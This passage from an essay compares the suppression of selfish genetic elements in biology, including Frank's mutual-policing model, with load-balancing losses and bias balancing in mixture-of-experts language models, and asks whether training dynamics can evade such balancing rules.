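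Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this argument into a model. They consider a gene that distorts some trait of the organism to increase its own transmission, such as a gene on the X chromosome that kills sperm carrying a Y and so produces too many daughters. An organism with one copy of the distorter passes it to a fraction $(1+t)/2$ of its offspring, but has fewer offspring by a fraction $c_{\text{trait}}$. The distorter spreads if

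$$c_{\text{trait}} < t\,(1-c_{\text{trait}}).$$

With $t = 0.5$ and a cost of 20%, the carrier passes the distorter to 75% of its offspring. It has 0.8 times as many offspring as normal, so the distorter gets the equivalent of 0.6 copies where an ordinary gene gets 0.5. A suppressor that restores fair transmission has a cost of its own, $c_{\text{sup}}$, and spreads if

$$c_{\text{sup}} < c_{\text{trait}}.$$

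A suppressor that reduces fitness by 5% would therefore spread in this example, but one that reduces it by 25% would not. Weak distorters escape suppression because they do so little harm. But selection favours variants with higher transmission, so distorters become stronger until the harm passes the threshold and a suppressor spreads.

New distorters keep arising, so some distortion remains at any time. If distorters of strength $k$ can arise in a fraction $\theta$ of the genome, and suppressors in the rest, the long-run average is about

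$$\frac{k\,\theta\,\rho_D}{(1-\theta)\,\rho_S}$$

where $\rho_D$ and $\rho_S$ are the rates at which each gene location produces new distorters and suppressors. Scott and West estimate $\theta$ at about 0.04 for genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters in humans. With equal rates and $k = 0.6$, the average distortion is then only 0.025.

Evidence from fruit flies supports the model. Populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger sex-ratio distortion also have stronger suppression, and laboratory populations of two species evolved suppressors after researchers introduced a distorter. Crosses between species can reveal distorters that suppressors had hidden. In one well-studied case, a suppressor called *Nmy* destroys the RNA messages of a distorter called *Dox*, probably with negligible harm to the fly.

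The model leaves out selfish genes that spread without changing a trait, including the Segregation Distorter system. Suppressors evolve against that system too, and *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* reports that they were widespread in a natural population. But suppression doesn't always succeed, and *Ancient gene drives* discusses selfish genes that may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years.

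Suppressors can also be selfish. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a yeast gene that mimics a rival gene's antidote. The suppressor protects only the spores that inherit it, so it benefits when the poison kills the others.

### Transposons and tumours

Transposons are stretches of DNA that move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. Cells silence many of them with small RNA molecules that match the transposon's sequence, much as *Nmy* silences *Dox*. In defences against tumours, by contrast, a cell with damaged DNA can stop dividing or destroy itself, and immune cells kill some of the abnormal cells that remain. Frank cites a proposal that larger, longer-lived animals have evolved stronger controls on cell growth, which would explain why humans get cancer about as often as mice despite needing far more cell divisions.

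Both defences depend on recognising a feature of the offending part, such as its sequence or its damage. They can't rely on growth alone, because the body would then attack healing wounds. A balancing rule uses only token counts, so it treats an expert that handles a common kind of text well the same as one that received its tokens by chance early in training.

### Frank's model of mutual policing

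Frank's general model, first published in 1995, describes a group whose members compete for shared resources and also restrain one another. An individual invests $z$ in competing and $a$ in policing, and bars mark the group's averages. Its fitness is

$$w = (1 - ca - dz)\left[\bar a + (1-\bar a)\frac{z}{\bar z}\right]\big[1 - (1-\bar a)\,\bar z\big].$$

The first factor is the individual's vigour, which falls with its own policing (at rate $c$) and with competing (at rate $d$). The second is its share of the resources. The group divides a fraction $\bar a$ equally, and the rest goes to members in proportion to how hard they compete. The third is the success of the whole group, which competition lowers unless policing represses it.

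Policing reduces the return on competing through the second factor. An individual that competes 20% harder than average gets a 20% larger share without policing but only 10% more at $\bar a = 0.5$. Policing can still lead individuals to compete harder. If competing costs nothing ($d = 0$) and members have relatedness $r$, Frank's formula implies that competitiveness settles at

$$z^* = \frac{1-r}{1-a(1-r)}.$$

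The table uses a relatedness of 0.2.

| Policing, $a$ | Extra share for competing 20% harder | Competitiveness that evolves | Group success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 2.86 | 0.71 |

The group does better with more policing even though its members compete harder. Frank compares the members to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until someone brings them to the surface. If competing is itself harmful, policing can reduce competition instead.

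Policing first appears only if it pays. Without it, competitiveness is $1-r$ and everyone's fitness is $r$. A little policing costs the individual $c$ times its fitness. It also raises the group's average policing by $r$ times as much, and each unit of that average restores $1-r$ of group success. The gain, $r(1-r)$, exceeds the cost, $cr$, when

$$r < 1-c.$$

Low relatedness therefore favours policing, because close relatives already restrain themselves.

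### Frank's policing and a balancing coefficient

Frank's $a$ and the coefficient $\alpha$ of a balancing loss both make it less rewarding to get ahead, but in different ways. Policing multiplies the return on competing by $1-a$. The exact equivalent in a mixture layer would be to distribute a fraction $a$ of the tokens evenly and let the router assign the rest. If expert $i$ would otherwise receive a share $p_i$, it would then receive

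$$\frac{a}{N} + (1-a)\,p_i.$$

With four experts and $a = 0.5$, a leader with 70% of the tokens would drop to 47.5%. At $a = 1$, routing would not depend on a token's content, similar to the random routing that left a GPT-2-sized model slightly worse than a dense network.

A balancing loss instead adds a penalty that grows with an expert's load. With four experts and $\alpha = 0.01$, each unit of share adds 0.028 to the loss for an expert with 70% of the load and 0.004 for one with 10%. An expert can still keep a large load if it lowers the prediction loss by more than the penalty.

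In Kiselev's two-expert model, a load correction of 1 cuts a reinforcement of 3 to 2, as policing at $a = 1/3$ would. This match depends on the model's simplifying assumption that every selection brings the same gain, whether or not it improves a prediction.

Policing and balancing also differ in who or what bears the burden. In Frank's model, those who police lose some of their own vigour. But the gradient of a balancing loss can pass back through earlier layers and change parts of the network unrelated to the imbalance. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) asks whether a block in layer 1 should be responsible for the load in layer 10.

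### Bias balancing is closer to homeostasis

Bias balancing helps underused experts, so it looks like negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does better when it is rare. The standard example is the sex ratio. In a population of 80 females and 20 males, the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female, because every child has one mother and one father. Parents that produce more sons therefore have more grandchildren, and males become more common until the sexes are about equal in number.

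*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) gives a similar example from machine learning. Two learners that specialise in the same conditions split the reward, while a learner alone in its niche keeps the full reward, so a learner earns more by moving to a less crowded niche.

In both examples, being rare brings a real advantage. The bias raises an underused expert's chance of selection, but being underused does not make the expert more useful. It may well be worse, because it has had less training.

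Neurons' regulation of their own activity is a better analogy. In synaptic scaling, a neuron that has been too active for a long time weakens all its excitatory inputs together, and one that has been too quiet strengthens them. Neurons can also change how easily they fire. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) applied this idea to small artificial networks by giving each unit a threshold that slowly rises if the unit is active too often and falls if it is active too rarely. This adjustment does not change the weights that determine what the unit responds to.

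This threshold is almost the same as an expert's bias, which similarly leaves the router vector unchanged. Synaptic scaling is less similar because it multiplies the inputs instead of adding to them.

Memory also separates the two comparisons. Under the fixed-step rule, an expert's bias after many batches is

$$b_i = u \times (\text{batches below average} - \text{batches above average}).$$

The bias adds up past errors, a method engineers call integral control, whereas a frequency-dependent advantage depends only on how common the types are now. *Biophysical models of intrinsic homeostasis* (2022), a review, notes that most models of how neurons regulate themselves use integral controllers.

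Bias balancing, like homeostasis, has a target level. In the fixed-score case that Han and Zhong analysed, each expert's load ends up within $N-1$ tokens of the target. Bias balancing can also work with local information, because the average load $kT/N$ is known in advance and updating an expert's bias takes only that expert's own token count. *From asynchronous states to Griffiths phases and back* (2023) used a similarly local scaling rule to steady a simulated network of neurons.

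The match is incomplete because a neuron can become quieter without making another more active, whereas every place an expert loses goes to a different expert. Each expert also has the same target, although nothing about language suggests that its natural divisions are equal in size.

### Imposed rules resemble domestication

Biological policing spread because it benefited those that did it, their relatives or their group. Experts do not restrain one another. Engineers write the balancing rule into the training software, partly to suit their hardware. Shazeer and colleagues, for example, started with an even load to avoid running out of memory. Li observes that a balancing loss has to both prevent collapse and keep devices evenly busy, although the hardware may need an even load when the model needs an uneven one.

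Frank describes a closer parallel, which he calls domestication. A dominant partner, such as an animal that hosts microbes, represses competition among its subordinates for its own benefit. In an experiment he cites, researchers took ants that grow fungus for food and gave small groups of them fungus from their own colony or from another one. The ants always tended their own fungus but chewed up some of the foreign strains, which might have competed with their crop.

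Engineers impose balancing rules on the experts, much as ants control the fungus they farm. The engineers can therefore keep a rule that doesn't benefit the experts it restrains, or even one that makes predictions slightly worse, if it saves enough computing time. Because the restraint comes from outside, these rules lack much of what interests biologists about mutual policing, which is how restraint can arise among the competitors themselves.

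### Penalties without harm

A suppressor gene spreads only if the distortion reduces fitness more than suppressing it does. Balancing rules, by contrast, act on an expert because it receives many tokens, whether or not this harms the model.

*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) shows how a penalty that pushes expert usage towards equality can do harm in a simple setting. The researchers fitted mixtures of linear functions to data from a known mixture, with and without the penalty. The penalty could reduce the number of successful runs even when the true components were equally common. After training, the researchers kept only the experts with the largest weights. Without the penalty, a model needed about as many experts as the true mixture had components. Strongly balanced models needed nearly all their experts, which suggests that the penalty had split each component among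 several experts.

*E = T*H/(O+B)* likewise argues that forced uniformity may be counterproductive. On a ten-class image task, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 84.6% when the weight of the balancing loss rose from 0.40 to 0.85, and two of the 16 experts were dead, compared with none at the lower weight. This appears to be a single comparison. The paper also credits a balancing loss with reviving dead experts on a harder task, so it doesn't support dropping such losses.

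Some routing methods respond to a form of harm. Li and colleagues describe an earlier method, Solving Token Gradient Conflict, which compares each token's gradient with the average for its expert and penalises the assignment if the two conflict. This is closer to biological policing than any load penalty is, because it detects interference. In their second set of experiments, Li and colleagues' own method, which groups compatible gradients, also spread the load more evenly than training on the prediction task alone. Removing conflicts can therefore even out the load somewhat without a rule that targets load.

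### Does anything evade a balancing rule?

Selfish genes and their suppressors evolve against each other. Training would show evasion in the same sense only if something restored an expert's advantage after a balancing rule had reduced it, and did so in response to the rule. Experts don't reproduce, so resistant variants can't spread among them, but gradient descent could still lower a penalty without producing the result the penalty's designers intended.

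Xu and colleagues point out that inputs can concentrate on different experts while total loads stay balanced. Suppose each of four experts receives a quarter of the tokens, always with a softmax share of 97%. The balancing loss is at its balanced value, although the other three experts share only 3% for any single token. Specialisation requires some concentration of this kind, and it isn't evasion, because no expert has more than its quarter and the rule never limited concentration on individual tokens.

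The router adapts to the balancing penalty by learning to ignore what all tokens share, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove for a router trained only to balance load. This counts as compliance with the rule because it removes a cause of uneven load. However, a real router learns to predict text at the same time, which the proof does not cover.

The usual loss has a possible loophole. In the earlier example, where one expert wins 70% of the tokens by tiny margins, the penalty is smaller than for perfect balance. A router that moved towards such a state would reduce its penalty while that expert kept its load. The gradient works against this, though, and there appears to be no report of a trained model doing it.

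Bias balancing can look like an arms race. The prediction task may raise a busy expert's score while the balancing rule lowers its bias, and if the score changes faster, the expert keeps its lead for a while. With sigmoid scores, one expert's score can never exceed another's by more than 1, so the bias eventually catches up. But the score doesn't rise in response to the bias, because the bias is not part of the training objective and training produces no gradient to offset it.

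A better candidate for evasion is influence that doesn't depend on load, such as the influence of the "super experts" identified by Su and colleagues. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found one that ranked 24th from the bottom by usage in one count. Such influence would count as evasion only if limits on load caused some experts to become influential in other ways, which studies of finished models can't show. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without balancing and comparing how many super experts each version develops.
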